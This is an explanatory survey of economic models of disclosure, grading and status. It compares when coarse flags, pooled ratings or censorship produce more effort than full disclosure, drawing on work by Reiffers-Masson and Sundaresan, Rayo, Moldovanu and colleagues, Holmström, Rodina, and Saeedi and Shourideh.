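The integral is the average extra saving if every household that would miss the mark in private saves more to reach it. The last condition ensures that they all do. Saving t lowers the payoff of the household with w = 0 by αt²/2, and if everyone has a flag, it gains βE[w] from being seen as average instead of the least keen. The falling density rules out any other equilibrium, as the last section explained.

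The last two conditions conflict, since a higher mark adds more saving but is harder for the least keen household to reach. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, they require αt²/2 to be above β and also below β/2, so no mark meets both. There may be no such mark even if the density falls as w rises. For example, no mark meets both conditions when w follows an exponential distribution, where the share of households with w above x is e^(−x). With α = β = 1, full disclosure then adds 0.72 to average saving and the best flag only 0.66. A mark can meet both conditions only if enough households are near the bottom that the density at w = 0, multiplied by the average w, is above 1. This product is ½ for the even spread and exactly 1 for the exponential distribution.

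Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's example uses a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5 and scale 1, in which the share of households with w above x is e^(−√x). The average w is 2, but half the households have w below 0.48, and one in twenty has w above 9. With α = β = 1, marks between about 1.77 and 2 meet both conditions. The table compares a flag at 1.99 with the other rules.

| Type (w) | Saving if the company publishes nothing | Saving with a flag at 1.99 | Saving under full disclosure |
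|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 0.48 (the median) | 0.48 | 1.99 | 1.17 |
| 2 (the average) | 2 | 2 | 2.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Average over all households | 2 | 3.17 | 2.63 |

The keenest households save one unit less with the flag than with exact figures, but about 65 percent of households save more, some of them much more. The flag does better even when the reputational motive is weak. With β = 0.1 and a mark of 0.63, average saving is 2.25 with the flag and less than 2.1 with exact figures.

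With the mark at 1.99, every household earns the flag, as with the mark of 0.2 in the last section. The neighbours therefore learn nothing from it, and everyone has the average reputation, here 2. Reaching the mark costs the least keen household 1.98. It will do so only if the neighbours would assume that a household without a flag had a w of 0.02 or less, which is close to the worst belief possible.

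A lower mark is safer. At 1.5, average saving is 2.81, and the equilibrium holds if neighbours would assume a w of 0.87 or less for a household without a flag. Marks down to about 1.25 do at least as well as exact figures, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Occasional errors make the harsh belief reasonable, as in the last section. If the meters wrongly withhold the flag from 1 percent of the households that earn it, about 9 percent deliberately miss the 1.99 mark, and average saving falls to about 2.99, well above 2.63.

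### Why the spread of types matters

A rough formula explains these results. The households that stretch for a flag have w between u and αt, and the distance αt − u is √(2αβX), where X is the gap between the two reputations. If the density is roughly constant at f over that range, their extra saving adds up to the area of a triangle, f·(αt − u)²/(2α), which equals

β·f·X

Full disclosure adds close to β when the reputational motive is weak, because nearly every household then gets almost the full effect. So the flag does better than full disclosure if f·X, the density times the gap, is above 1 somewhere in the population.

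With an even spread, f is 1 and X is ½, so the flag adds at most half as much as exact figures. For a bell curve, f·X is at most about 0.64. For the exponential distribution, it approaches 1 at the bottom and is lower everywhere else. For the Weibull distribution, it is about 3.1 at w = 0.1 and 1.3 at w = 0.5, then drops to 0.87 at w = 1.

The flag does well in the Weibull population because many households are close together near the bottom, so a cutoff there changes what many of them do. The flag also creates a large gap in reputation, because households that earn it are grouped with the few whose w is very high. Exact figures would separate out those few, and ordinary households would no longer gain reputation from the association.

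### Adding more marks

A company isn't limited to one flag. Suppose it sets several marks, t₁, t₂ and so on, and publishes which category each household falls in. Write vₙ for the lowest type that reaches the mark tₙ. With w spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average w in a category is halfway between its two ends, so the household at vₙ is indifferent if

(αtₙ − vₙ)²/(2α) = β(vₙ₊₁ − vₙ₋₁)/2

Here v₀ is 0 and, with N categories, v_N is 1. (Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan's general version of this equation leaves out β, but their version for an even spread includes it.) The left side is also the extra saving that the mark tₙ produces, by the same triangle as before. When we add up the right side over all N − 1 marks, most of the terms cancel, and the total gain over publishing nothing is

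(β/2)(1 + v₍N−1₎ − v₁)

This holds if no mark is above 1/α and the marks are far enough apart that households stretching to reach one mark would have passed the mark below it in private.

With a single mark, v₍N−1₎ and v₁ are the same, which gives the β/2 of the last section. Further marks add to this by spreading out the lowest and highest cutoffs. Even so, the gain can't exceed β, so a single well-placed mark always achieves at least half of it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the results are:

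| What the company publishes | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| One mark, anywhere from 0.32 to 1 | 0.550 |
| Marks at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.562 |
| Marks at 0.26 and 1 | 0.584 |
| Marks at 0.22, 0.77 and 1 | 0.589 |
| Exact figures | 0.595 |

Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan worked out the case with marks at 1/3 and 2/3, where v₁ is 0.14 and v₂ is 0.37. This pair improves on a single mark by only about a third as much as the pair at 0.26 and 1 does, and moving the marks matters more here than adding a third one. With the better pair, almost every household reaches the lower mark, and only those with w above about 0.68 reach the higher one.

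The exact positions matter less. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan point out that people relate more easily to round numbers, so a sponsorship level of $1,000 may work better than a calculated optimum of $1,023.11. In this example, rounding 0.26 to 0.25 lowers average saving by only about 0.003.

### When keener agents value reputation more

So far, every household has placed the same value on a unit of reputation. Rayo (2013), in *Monopolistic signal provision*, studied a monopolist who sells status symbols to customers who value status differently. As in the household model, status is what others expect a person's type to be, given the symbol he bought. In terms of saving electricity, the simplest version gives each household the payoff

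w·(reputation) − a

Households no longer enjoy saving power, each unit costs them the same, and keener households care more about their reputation.

Suppose the company changes its rule so that households at some particular w get a slightly better reputation. They will save more in return, in proportion to w. But imitating them is now more attractive to every household with a higher w, so the company has to accept a little less saving from all of those. The share of households above w is 1 − F(w), so the net gain for each household whose reputation improves is proportional to

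J(w) = w − (1 − F(w))/f(w)

Average saving is the average across households of reputation times J(w). The average reputation is fixed, so the company can only choose how to distribute reputation among households, and it can't give a household with a higher w a lower reputation. If J rises with w, the company wants reputations to differ as much as possible, so full disclosure is best. Where J falls, the company would like to give households with lower w the better reputation, but it can't, so it pools the households in that range into one category.

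When w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, J(w) is 2w − 1, which increases with w. Full disclosure gives an average saving of 1/6. A flag for the top half gives 1/8, or 75 percent of that. N equal categories give 1 − 1/N² of the full-disclosure saving, so three categories reach 89 percent and four reach 94 percent.

In the Weibull case, J(w) is w − 2√w, which falls until w = 1 and then rises. The best rule is to pool all households with w below about 2.54 and publish exact figures for the rest. The pool extends past 1 because the company should keep adding households until J at the edge equals the average J inside, which is about −0.65. This puts 80 percent of households in one category but raises average saving by less than 1 percent, from 12 to about 12.1.

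In the same population, with the household's original payoff, a flag beat exact figures by a fifth. Under that payoff, costs grow with the square of saving, so the first units cost little even for households that don't care about power, and keen households stop about β beyond what they would save in private. A low threshold for the flag therefore gains a lot of saving and loses little. In Rayo's version, every unit costs the same, and keen households, who value reputation most, do most of the saving. The best single flag then goes to only about 3 percent of households and gives average saving of 7.3. A designer who knows the spread of types but not how costs rise can therefore tell which types to consider pooling, but not whether pooling them is worthwhile.

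Rayo also shows why a seller might pool customers. Pooling lowers the total value that customers get from status, but it lets the seller keep more of what is left.

### Contests for rank

In many organisations, people care more about their rank than about what others infer from it. In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) studied n contestants who differ in ability, each knowing only his own. The designer fixes the sizes of the classes in advance, then sorts contestants into them by effort. A contestant's status is the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones, and effort is easier for the more able.

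With two classes, moving up is worth n, however the designer divides the contestants. Someone in the top class has all r of the lower class beneath him, while someone in the lower class has n − r people above him. Total effort is then

n·(n − r)·E(r)

where E(r) is the expected ability of the r-th weakest contestant, the strongest one left out of the top class. As in an auction, the best loser sets the price of winning. With ten contestants whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two classes of five give a total effort of about 22.7. Giving everyone a separate rank gives 30.

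Whether more classes help depends on the *failure rate*, f/(1 − F). The term comes from engineering, where it measures how likely a part that has lasted this long is to fail now. Here it measures the share of people at or above a given ability who are right at that level. If the failure rate rises with ability, few people are far ahead of the rest. It rises for the uniform and normal distributions, is constant for the exponential distribution, and falls in the Weibull example.

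Moldovanu and colleagues prove that every contestant should have a separate rank if the ability distribution has an increasing failure rate. Splitting a class encourages contestants who end up in its upper part and discourages those who end up in its lower part, and an increasing failure rate ensures that the encouragement outweighs the discouragement. For any distribution, the best set of classes has exactly one person in the top class, because splitting that class doesn't affect anyone below it.

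If the distribution function is sufficiently concave, meaning that most people have low ability, it is best to have two classes, with a single winner in one and everyone else in the other. With three contestants whose abilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then cubed, a single winner and a full ranking produce the same total effort, 0.6. If the abilities are raised to the fourth power instead, the single winner produces more effort, 0.43 compared with 0.40. Moldovanu and colleagues explain that when talent is rare, mediocre contestants have a real chance at one big prize, and a highly able contestant, who faces little competition, needs a big prize to work hard.

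They also show that when the failure rate rises, the best ladder with two classes produces at least half the effort of the full ranking. Total effort is a weighted sum of terms (n − r)·E(r), one for each boundary between classes. With two classes the single weight is n, and with more classes the weights add up to less than 2n, so no ladder can produce more than twice as much as the best one with two classes. The terms cancel as they did for households with several marks, and this step doesn't depend on the failure rate. When abilities are evenly spread, the best ladder with two classes produces at least three quarters of the effort of the full ranking.

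When more agents join a contest, the designer can always keep total effort from falling by adding them to the lowest class. Adding them to the top class instead creates more prizes, and total effort can fall because the most able agents no longer have to work as hard.

### Leaving some people out

Xiao (2026), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, extends this to very large groups and allows the designer to exclude people. A person's status is the share of people below him plus half the share at the same level, and anyone who stays out has a status of zero. In the application to organisations, the designer sets a minimum effort, and everyone who falls short gets nothing.

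The answer depends on the same J. If J rises with type, the designer should give each participant a separate rank and exclude everyone whose J is negative, which is the lower half if types are spread evenly. If J falls over some range of types, pooling the people in that range may be better. A rising failure rate implies a rising J, so it is sufficient for full ranking to be best, but it is not necessary, as Moldovanu and colleagues also noted. For the Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth, the failure rate falls throughout, but J still rises and full ranking is still best.

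Xiao proves that a single level, open to anyone who pays the price, earns at least half the maximum revenue for any distribution. If the seller could give every buyer the highest possible status, 1, a single price would be best, and it would earn at least as much as any real ranking. In reality the buyers share one level, but no one ranks above them, so each has a status of at least ½ and will pay at least half that price.

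The actual share is usually much higher. It is 92.4 percent for the uniform distribution, 91.9 percent for the exponential distribution and at least 79 percent for Pareto distributions. The uniform figure is well above Moldovanu and colleagues' three quarters because people who stay out have no status, which makes a single level worth more.

A household with no flag still has a reputation among its neighbours, who assume its w is the average for households without one. Excluding households is then the same as putting them in a bottom category, and the guarantee of one half can fail. For example, in Rayo's version of the payoff, if the share of households with w above x is x^(−2.1) for x ≥ 1, the best single flag produces only about 14 percent of the saving that exact figures do. The flag treats a household with w = 10 the same as one with w = 100, whereas exact figures give the keenest households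 a reason to save far more.

### Grades for exams

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found a stronger case for categories among students who care about their rank in class and whose scores depend partly on luck. When abilities are very different, the best fixed grading scale is always coarse and gives fewer A's than there are top students.

Suppose a class has two strong and two weak students, and each student's status is the number of classmates with a lower grade minus the number with a higher one. A strong student scores anywhere from 90 to 100 if he works and from 80 to 90 if he doesn't. A weak student scores anywhere from 50 to 60 if he works and from 40 to 50 if he doesn't. If the teacher publishes exact scores, a strong student beats the weak ones without working, so he works only to keep up with the other strong student. The weak students likewise compete only with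 each other. Working raises each student's expected status by 1 if everyone else works.

Suppose the teacher gives an A for 94 or more, a B for 50 up to 94 and a C below 50. A strong student who works has a 60 percent chance of an A. If he doesn't work, he gets a B, the same grade as a weak student who works. Working therefore affects how he ranks against all three classmates, and it raises his expected status by 1.8. The weak students also gain 1.8 from working, because a B sometimes ties them with a strong student. If the teacher lowered the mark for an A to 90, both strong students could be sure of an A by working. The weak students could then never tie with them, and working would raise a weak student's status by only 1 again.

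Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that grading on a fixed scale motivates students better than grading on a curve, provided that the students' scores are independent. On a curve, the teacher decides in advance how many students get each grade, just as the designer in Moldovanu and colleagues' model decides how many people go in each class.

### Where the assumptions differ

| Source | What agents care about | What they give up | When pooling helps |
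|---|---|---|---|
| Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan | Their expected type, valued equally by all | Effort with a rising cost, partly enjoyed | Low types are common and a few types are very high |
| Rayo | Their expected type, valued more by high types | Money | J falls over some range of types |
| Moldovanu and colleagues | The number of people below minus the number above | Effort, which costs the able less | Talent is rare enough |
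| Xiao | The share of people below plus half the share level with them | Money or effort | J falls over some range of types |
| Dubey and Geanakoplos | Their rank in the class | A choice between working and shirking, with luck in the score | Abilities are very different |

Moldovanu and colleagues' result about full ranking is compatible with Dubey and Geanakoplos's result about coarse grades because the two models differ in what effort can change and in what the designer wants. In the contest, a contestant can always do slightly more to overtake the person just ahead, so every extra rank gives someone a reason to try. In the exam, students either work or don't, and no amount of work lifts a weak student above a strong one, so exact scores create distinctions that effort can't change. Moldovanu and colleagues' designer wants the highest total effort, whereas the teacher wants every student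 to work, so she has to worry about the student with the weakest incentive.

The answer also depends on how people feel about sharing a category. In Xiao's analysis, if people value only being strictly above others, pooling them destroys status and, under mild conditions, the designer should never do it. If they value being level with someone as much as being above him, the designer should put all participants in one category. Moldovanu and colleagues' measure of status is midway between these two cases.

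The value of rank may also level off near the top. Suppose types are spread evenly, and a person whose status is s on Xiao's scale values it at 1 − (1 − s)² instead of s. The designer then does slightly better by putting the top quarter in one class than by ranking them separately, which reverses Moldovanu and colleagues' rule that the top class should contain one person. Xiao's general condition for a full ranking under such preferences is that J times the marginal value of status keeps rising with rank.

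Moldovanu and colleagues also consider a contest in which status comes entirely from pay. The designer has a fixed budget, and contestants leave if their pay doesn't make up for a low position. If the budget is large enough to keep everyone in, two classes are best whatever the spread of ability, with one highly paid winner and everyone else on the same low pay. Each extra class at the bottom would lower someone's status, and compensating that person would reduce the top prize.

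## Rating noisy performance when agents do not know their own ability

In Dubey and Geanakoplos's exam, luck affects the scores, but each student knows whether he is strong or weak. Bengt Holmström modelled an employee who doesn't know his own ability. His paper circulated from 1982 and was published in 1999, and most later work on career concerns builds on it.

### Holmström's model

An employee's output is

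y = η + e + ε

where η is his ability, e is his effort and ε is luck. Neither he nor anyone else knows η. Everyone knows only that ability follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and variance σ_η², and that luck follows one with mean zero and variance σ_ε². His current employer pays him a fixed salary, so working harder earns him nothing now. But other employers see y and later compete to hire him, which drives his wage up to the ability they expect him to have. They are the audience, and the wage is his reputation.

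These employers can't see his effort, but they can work out how much effort someone in his position would choose. Call that e*. They subtract it from his output, which leaves ability plus luck, and they credit him with a share s of anything above or below the average:

wage = m + s(y − e* − m), where s = σ_η²/(σ_η² + σ_ε²)

The share is large when people differ a lot in ability and luck matters little. One more unit of effort raises output by one unit and the wage by s, so he works until another unit would cost him s:

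c′(e*) = σ_η²/(σ_η² + σ_ε²)

If he values each unit of reputation at β, the right side is multiplied by β. In the examples below, β is 1, and effort costs e²/2 unless the example gives a different cost.

Suppose ability and luck both have a variance of 1, so s is ½ and he chooses an effort of 0.5. Employers expect this and subtract 0.5 from his performance, so his average wage is m, the same as if nobody worked. If he stopped working, employers would still subtract 0.5, so his wage would fall by 0.25 on average and he would save only 0.125 in effort. So he works to avoid looking worse than he is, much as the households do under full disclosure. Here everyone makes the same effort, unlike the households, because nobody knows anything about himself that would change his choice.

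The designer is the current employer, who decides what outsiders see. If it publishes the figure with a random error, the error's variance is added to σ_ε² in the formula and effort falls. An error with a variance of 2 would cut effort from 0.5 to 0.25. Greater uncertainty about ability raises effort, because employers have more to learn from the agent's output. If the variance of ability rose from 1 to 3, effort would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

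*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) shows, for many distributions besides the bell curve, that evidence other than output also changes how hard the employee works. An independent test of ability lowers his effort because employers then rely less on output. Evidence about luck, such as sales figures for the whole industry, raises his effort because employers can correct for some of the luck and rely more on his output.

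Holmström's paper contains some mathematical errors in its treatment of the normal case. Heinsalu (2018) corrected them in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

### The incentive as a covariance

To compare other rules and distributions, we need a formula that doesn't assume the wage rises in a straight line, and Dewatripont and colleagues derive one from the same idea. Let w(y) be the wage an employee can expect after output y. Let ℓ(y), which statisticians call the score, be the percentage rate at which the likelihood of output y changes as effort rises. The score is positive for outputs that more effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.

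A little more effort shifts probability from some outputs to others, and the expected wage changes by the average of w(y)·ℓ(y). Since probabilities always add up to 1, the gains and losses in probability cancel, and ℓ averages zero. The average of a product is then the covariance of the two factors, so in equilibrium

c′(e*) = cov(w(y), ℓ(y))

The incentive is therefore strong when the outputs that bring high wages are also the strongest evidence of effort. For normal output, ℓ(y) is (y − ȳ)/Var(y), where ȳ is average output. When the audience sees exact output, the wage rises by s per unit of output, so the covariance is s, as Holmström found.

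The covariance can also be negative. In one of Dewatripont and colleagues' examples, a worker enjoys his job up to a point, and his effort wears out the machine he uses. The machine's condition also depends on his talent. If employers can see the machine, he works less than he would for his own enjoyment, because a machine in good condition makes him look talented.

If ability is normal and effort simply adds to output, the formula takes another form, which holds for any distribution of luck and any rule for reporting output:

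c′(e*) = Var(wage)/σ_η²

A rule can't change the average reputation, but it can change how widely reputations vary, and in this case effort depends only on that variation.

### How much effort a set of grades preserves

Suppose the designer publishes grades instead of exact output. An employee's wage is then the average wage in his grade. For normal output, dividing the incentive under grades by the incentive under exact figures gives

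share kept = Var(E[y | grade])/Var(y) = 1 − E[(y − E[y | grade])²]/Var(y)

The last fraction is the mean squared error from replacing each output with the average for its grade, divided by the variance of output. Choosing the best grades is therefore the same problem engineers solve when they store a signal using only a few levels. The table gives the best cuts, in standard deviations from average output, and the effort they produce in the example above.

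| What employers see | Best cuts | Share of the incentive kept | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | 0 |
| Two grades | 0 | 64% | 0.32 |
| Three grades | ±0.61 | 81% | 0.40 |
| Four grades | 0 and ±0.98 | 88% | 0.44 |
| Five grades | ±0.38 and ±1.24 | 92% | 0.46 |
| Exact output | – | 100% | 0.50 |

The two-grade figure can be checked directly from the example, where output has a standard deviation of about 1.41. An employee who passes earns 0.56 more than m, and one who fails earns 0.56 less, so passing raises the wage by 1.13. Near the pass mark, an extra 0.1 of effort raises the chance of passing by about 2.8 percentage points, which adds 0.032 to the expected wage, or 0.32 per unit of effort. A pass mark in the middle reduces effort by as much as a random error with a standard deviation three quarters that of output would.

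The exact position of the marks matters less than keeping them out of the tails. Four grades given to equal numbers of employees keep 86 percent of the incentive, and five keep 90 percent. A single pass mark keeps 58 percent if it is half a standard deviation from the average, 44 percent at one standard deviation, and only 13 percent at two, because almost everyone then gets the same grade. The designer has to measure these distances from the average output that employees will produce once the grades have affected their effort.

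For households, a flag could do better than exact figures if enough of them had a low w. If ability and luck are both normally distributed, no set of grades can do better than exact figures, because rounding always loses some of the variance.

The covariance formula covers only small changes in effort, so we also need to check that the employee wouldn't gain from a large one. With exact figures he wouldn't, because his wage rises linearly with effort while his cost rises at an increasing rate. With a pass mark, his chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve. Once he has cut his effort a lot, cutting it further barely lowers that chance, so he might save more in effort than he loses in wages by giving up entirely.

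With a pass mark at the average and an effort cost of e²/2, the employee won't give up if the full-disclosure incentive, β·s, is less than about 2.59 times the standard deviation of output, because the payoff then has a single peak. Giving up becomes attractive only when the incentive reaches about 3.9 times the standard deviation. In the example it is 0.35 times, and β would have to be about 11 for the employee to give up. A pass mark is most likely to cause this problem when the stakes are very high and luck plays little part.

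### When a pass mark beats exact scores

When output is not normally distributed, a pass mark can produce more effort than exact scores, as in an example from Dewatripont and colleagues. A student's ability is 0, 1 or 5, with equal probability, and he doesn't know which. His score is his ability, plus 1 if he works. His disutility from working is between 1/3 and 2/3.

If the school publishes scores, working helps a student only if his ability is 0, when it makes him look like a student of ability 1. That is worth 1/3 on average, which is less than the cost, so he doesn't work. If the school instead reveals only whether he scored at least 1, and employers expect students to work, a student who works passes and earns the average ability, 2. If he doesn't work, he fails with probability 1/3 and then earns 0, because employers know that only a student of ability 0 can fail. Not working therefore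 lowers his expected wage to 4/3, a loss of 2/3, which is more than the cost, so he works. The pass mark gives a stronger incentive because it groups a weak student who works with excellent students as well as mediocre ones.

*Incentives and information order with applications* (Ogaku 2015) gives a general account of how letter grades affect incentives, including the gaps between grades that Dewatripont and colleagues' conditions don't cover. Putting several scores in one grade reduces the incentive by the covariance, within that grade, between the ability employers would infer from each score and how strongly that score indicates effort. If both rise with the score, the covariance is never negative, so exact scores give the strongest incentive.

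In Ogaku's version of the example, working gives a student of ability 0 an even chance of scoring 1 and does nothing for anyone else. If employers expect students to work, working adds 1/9 to a student's expected wage with exact scores and 2/5 with a pass mark. Among students who pass, a score of 1 is evidence of effort but also of low ability, while a score of 5 is evidence of high ability but not of effort. The covariance among them is negative, so hiding whether a student scored 1 or 5 raises the incentive to work.

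Suppose that working also gives students of ability 1 a 50% chance of scoring 5. High scores are then the strongest evidence of effort, and exact scores do better, by 0.61 to 0.40. Ogaku notes that a researcher can check both conditions from scores and employers' beliefs, without knowing how ability varies across students.

### When employers' expectations weaken the incentive

Dewatripont and colleagues compare rules while holding fixed the effort that employers expect. If a rule changes what employees do, though, employers will come to expect something different, and their new expectations may change the incentive again. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, takes this into account and gives three conditions under which full disclosure leads to the highest effort:

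- the higher an output is, the more strongly it points to high effort
- a higher output never lowers employers' estimate of ability
- the gap in estimated ability between a high output and a low one doesn't shrink when employers expect more effort

Dewatripont and colleagues' result requires only conditions like the first two. The following example from Rodina meets those two conditions but not the one about the gap. Output is either high or low, and the employee chooses among three effort levels.

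| Effort | Chance of high output | Cost | Gap in estimated ability if employers expect this effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 0.19 | 2 |
| High | 2/3 | 0.51 | 1 |

The employee cares about his chance of high output times the gap, minus his cost. With exact reports, the gap is 2 if employers expect medium effort and 1 otherwise.

| Gap | Payoff from low effort | Payoff from medium effort | Payoff from high effort |
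|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.490 |

If employers expect medium effort, the gap is 2 and the employee chooses high effort. If they expect high effort, the gap shrinks to 1 and he chooses low effort. The only equilibrium with exact reports is therefore low effort. Medium effort requires a gap between about 1.1 and 1.9, which adding some noise to the report can produce.

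Suppose the employer reports a high output as high only six times in seven, and otherwise reports it as low. Of 14 employees making medium effort, seven have a high output. Employers see six high reports and eight low ones, and one of the eight is really high. The high reports therefore carry an estimate 1.75 above that of the low ones, and an employee with a high output gets one six times in seven, so the gap he faces is 1.5. Medium effort is then his best choice. (The rule printed in Rodina's paper reports a high output correctly only half the time. That gives a gap of 2/3, not the stated 3/2, which is too small to sustain medium effort.)

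In ordinary jobs, more effort can shrink the gap between how likely employers think a worker is to be able after a success and after a failure. Suppose half of all workers are able. At a routine task, able workers succeed 80 percent of the time without effort and 95 percent with it, while the others succeed 20 percent of the time without effort and 85 percent with it. If employers expect no effort, they believe a worker who succeeds is able with probability 0.8 and one who fails with probability 0.2, so the gap is 0.6. If they expect effort, the gap is only 0.28, because nearly everyone who tries succeeds. At a task so hard that nobody succeeds without trying, employers can learn about ability only if they expect effort, so Rodina's condition is more plausible there.

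Rodina also proves the converse that if the first two conditions hold but the gap shrinks strictly between some pair of effort levels, then for some cost of effort a noisy rule sustains more effort than full disclosure. The simplest version of the proof is not very convincing in practice. With the costs it uses, full disclosure has no equilibrium in which the employee sticks to one effort level, so there is no such level to compare with the effort under the noisy rule. Rodina notes that adding a third, lower effort level fixes this, since full disclosure then leads to that level.

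Another of Rodina's examples meets all of Dewatripont and colleagues' assumptions, and noise still raises effort. Output has a variance of 4, and exact figures lead to an effort of 0.25. But if employers expect an effort between 0.27 and 0.31, the informativeness of output about ability jumps. Exact figures then give an incentive of about 0.32, so the employee would choose an effort above that range, and no effort within it can be an equilibrium. Adding a random error with a variance of about 0.45 weakens the incentive just enough to make 0.29 an equilibrium. Rodina admits that this jump is artificial, although a smooth version works with a more complicated cost of effort.

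Dewatripont and colleagues acknowledge that they compare rules around a given equilibrium, and that several equilibria can exist when effort and talent reinforce each other. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) studies this problem for an employer who can also pay a bonus and wants the employee to work in every equilibrium. The bonus then has to be large enough to motivate work even under the market beliefs that give the weakest career incentive.

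### Other things the designer could reveal or hide

Evidence about ability usually weakens the incentive to try, but Rodina gives an exception. Two thirds of workers have high ability. Two thirds of tasks suit high ability, and the rest suit low ability. A worker who tries succeeds if his ability suits the task, and one who doesn't try always fails. Workers don't know which type of task they have.

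Suppose employers expect a worker to try. If they see only the result, his expected wage is 2/3 if he tries and 1/2 if he doesn't, because after a failure they think he is equally likely to have high or low ability. If they also know the type of task, a worker who doesn't try seems to have low ability whenever the task suits high ability, and his expected wage falls to 1/3. Revealing the task therefore doubles the reward for trying, from 1/6 to 1/3. Employers need to know the type of task to interpret a failure, even though being on a particular type doesn't itself help the worker.

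Even when all three of Rodina's conditions hold, the designer can sometimes do better by giving the employee a secret instruction. In one example, the employee works only if the gap between a high and a low output is at least 3. With exact reports, the gap is never more than 2, so he never works.

Now suppose the manager tosses a coin to decide whether to ask him to work, and outsiders don't see the result. The manager fully discloses a failure after a request, which leads to a wage of 0, and a success without a request, which leads to a wage of 5. He gives the same report for the other two outcomes, success after a request and failure without one, and that report leads to a wage of 3. After a request, success raises the agent's wage by 3 − 0 = 3, so he works. Without one, it raises his wage by only 5 − 3 = 2, so he doesn't. He therefore works half the time. This scheme depends on employers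 thinking that a failure without effort shows more ability than a success with it.

All of these results assume that the employee values each unit of reputation equally. If he cares only about a promotion, which he gets when his reputation passes some level, the designer's problem is closer to the prosecutor's. The designer can often raise effort by recommending promotion for the best outputs and some that fall slightly short.

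### When effort makes results riskier or steadier

In Holmström's model, effort raises output without changing how much it varies. Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study the best rating rule when effort also changes how much output varies. An intermediary, such as an online marketplace or a company that rates firms, sees a noisy result and commits to a rating. The market pays what it expects the agent's work to be worth, given the rating.

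A rating can only average wages across results. Suppose three results are equally likely and would bring wages of 1, 2 and 6 under full disclosure. Pooling the top two gives wages of 1, 4 and 4. No rating could give 1, 1 and 7, because the market would pay only 6 for the best result even if it knew the result. More precisely, the running total of wages, added from the worst result upwards, can never fall below its value under full disclosure, and the final total must be the same.

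Saeedi and Shourideh prove that every wage schedule that meets this limit and never pays less for a better result can be produced by some rating. Rodina proves the same for a finite number of results. Saeedi and Shourideh consider only such schedules because an agent could otherwise gain by hiding part of a good result. Under this restriction, the best rating never needs to involve chance. It reveals some results exactly and pools others with their neighbours. This depends on the result being noisy. They report that the best rating can involve chance when output follows exactly from the action, as with the household's meter.

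If higher results always point more strongly to effort, full disclosure gives the highest effort, because averaging can only flatten the wage schedule. Saeedi and Shourideh don't need Rodina's condition about the gap, because they assume that effort can vary continuously and that checking small changes in effort is enough. Suppose full disclosure gives a stronger incentive than the agent needs at some level of effort. If the incentive changes smoothly as expected effort rises, it will meet the rising cost at some higher level, which is an equilibrium under full disclosure. In Rodina's examples the incentive never meets the cost, because the agent has only three effort levels or because the incentive drops suddenly. A designer therefore has more reason to consider noise when effort comes in steps, such as accepting or declining a project.

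Both results concern a single agent whom the market judges on his own output. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, finds that full disclosure is no longer best when the designer can use colleagues' output in confidential ratings.

The answer also changes when effort makes results riskier. A researcher who tries something ambitious is more likely both to make a breakthrough and to have nothing to show. Publishing every result then leads to low wages after failures, which effort makes more likely. Saeedi and Shourideh prove that the best rule is *lower censorship*, which pools the worst results and publishes the rest exactly.

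In their example, the result has mean a and standard deviation a, where a is the agent's effort, and the market pays for the result itself. Let x be the number of standard deviations between a result and the average, negative if the result is below average. The score is then (x² + x − 1)/a. It is positive for results more than 0.62 standard deviations above average or more than 1.62 below, so very bad results are also a sign of effort. Under full disclosure, a unit of effort raises the expected wage by 1, and the agent chooses a = 1.

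Now suppose the designer pools every result with x below some cut z. Writing φ for the height of the bell curve at z and Φ for the share of results below it, the covariance formula gives an incentive of

φ²(1 + z)/Φ + φ(z² + z + 1) + 1 − Φ

The incentive is greatest when z is about 0.15 and the designer pools the lowest 56 percent of results. The incentive and the effort are then both about 1.22. The pool extends well past the disasters for the same reason as in Rayo's model, with the score taking the place of J.

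The agent has no reason to make a large change either. His equilibrium payoff is about 0.48, while giving up completely would earn him the wage for pooled results, about 0.36. Larger risks strengthen the effect. If the standard deviation is 2a, the best pool contains the lowest 69 percent, and effort rises to about 1.72.

Pooling raises effort but reduces the total benefit, net of cost, from 0.5 to 0.48. The average result is a and the cost of effort is a²/2, so the net benefit is greatest at an effort of 1, which full disclosure already achieves. Pooling makes sense only if effort also benefits people who don't pay for it, as research often does.

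When effort makes results steadier, the best rule is *upper censorship*, which pools the best results and publishes the rest exactly. For example, a maintenance engineer who works hard prevents breakdowns, but an exceptionally good month is mostly luck. Publishing bad results exactly gives him a reason to avoid them, and pooling the good ones removes the reward for luck. If effort reduces the standard deviation at the same rate as it raises it in the example, the calculation is symmetric, and pooling the best 56 percent of results raises the incentive from 1 to 1.22.

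| How effort changes results | Saeedi and Shourideh's examples | Rule that gives the most effort |
|---|---|---|
| It shifts all of them upwards | Routine tasks | Full disclosure |
| It makes both very good and very bad results more likely | Innovation, research and development | Pool the worst results (lower censorship) |
| It makes extreme results rarer | Maintenance | Pool the best results (upper censorship) |

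Pooling the lowest 56 percent can weaken the incentive as much as strengthen it, depending on how effort affects the standard deviation. The rule raises the incentive by 22 percent if each unit of effort adds one unit to the standard deviation. It lowers the incentive by 22 percent if effort has no effect on the standard deviation, and by two thirds if each unit of effort reduces the standard deviation by one unit. The incentive is unchanged when each unit of effort adds half a unit, so a slight increase in risk doesn't justify so large a pool.

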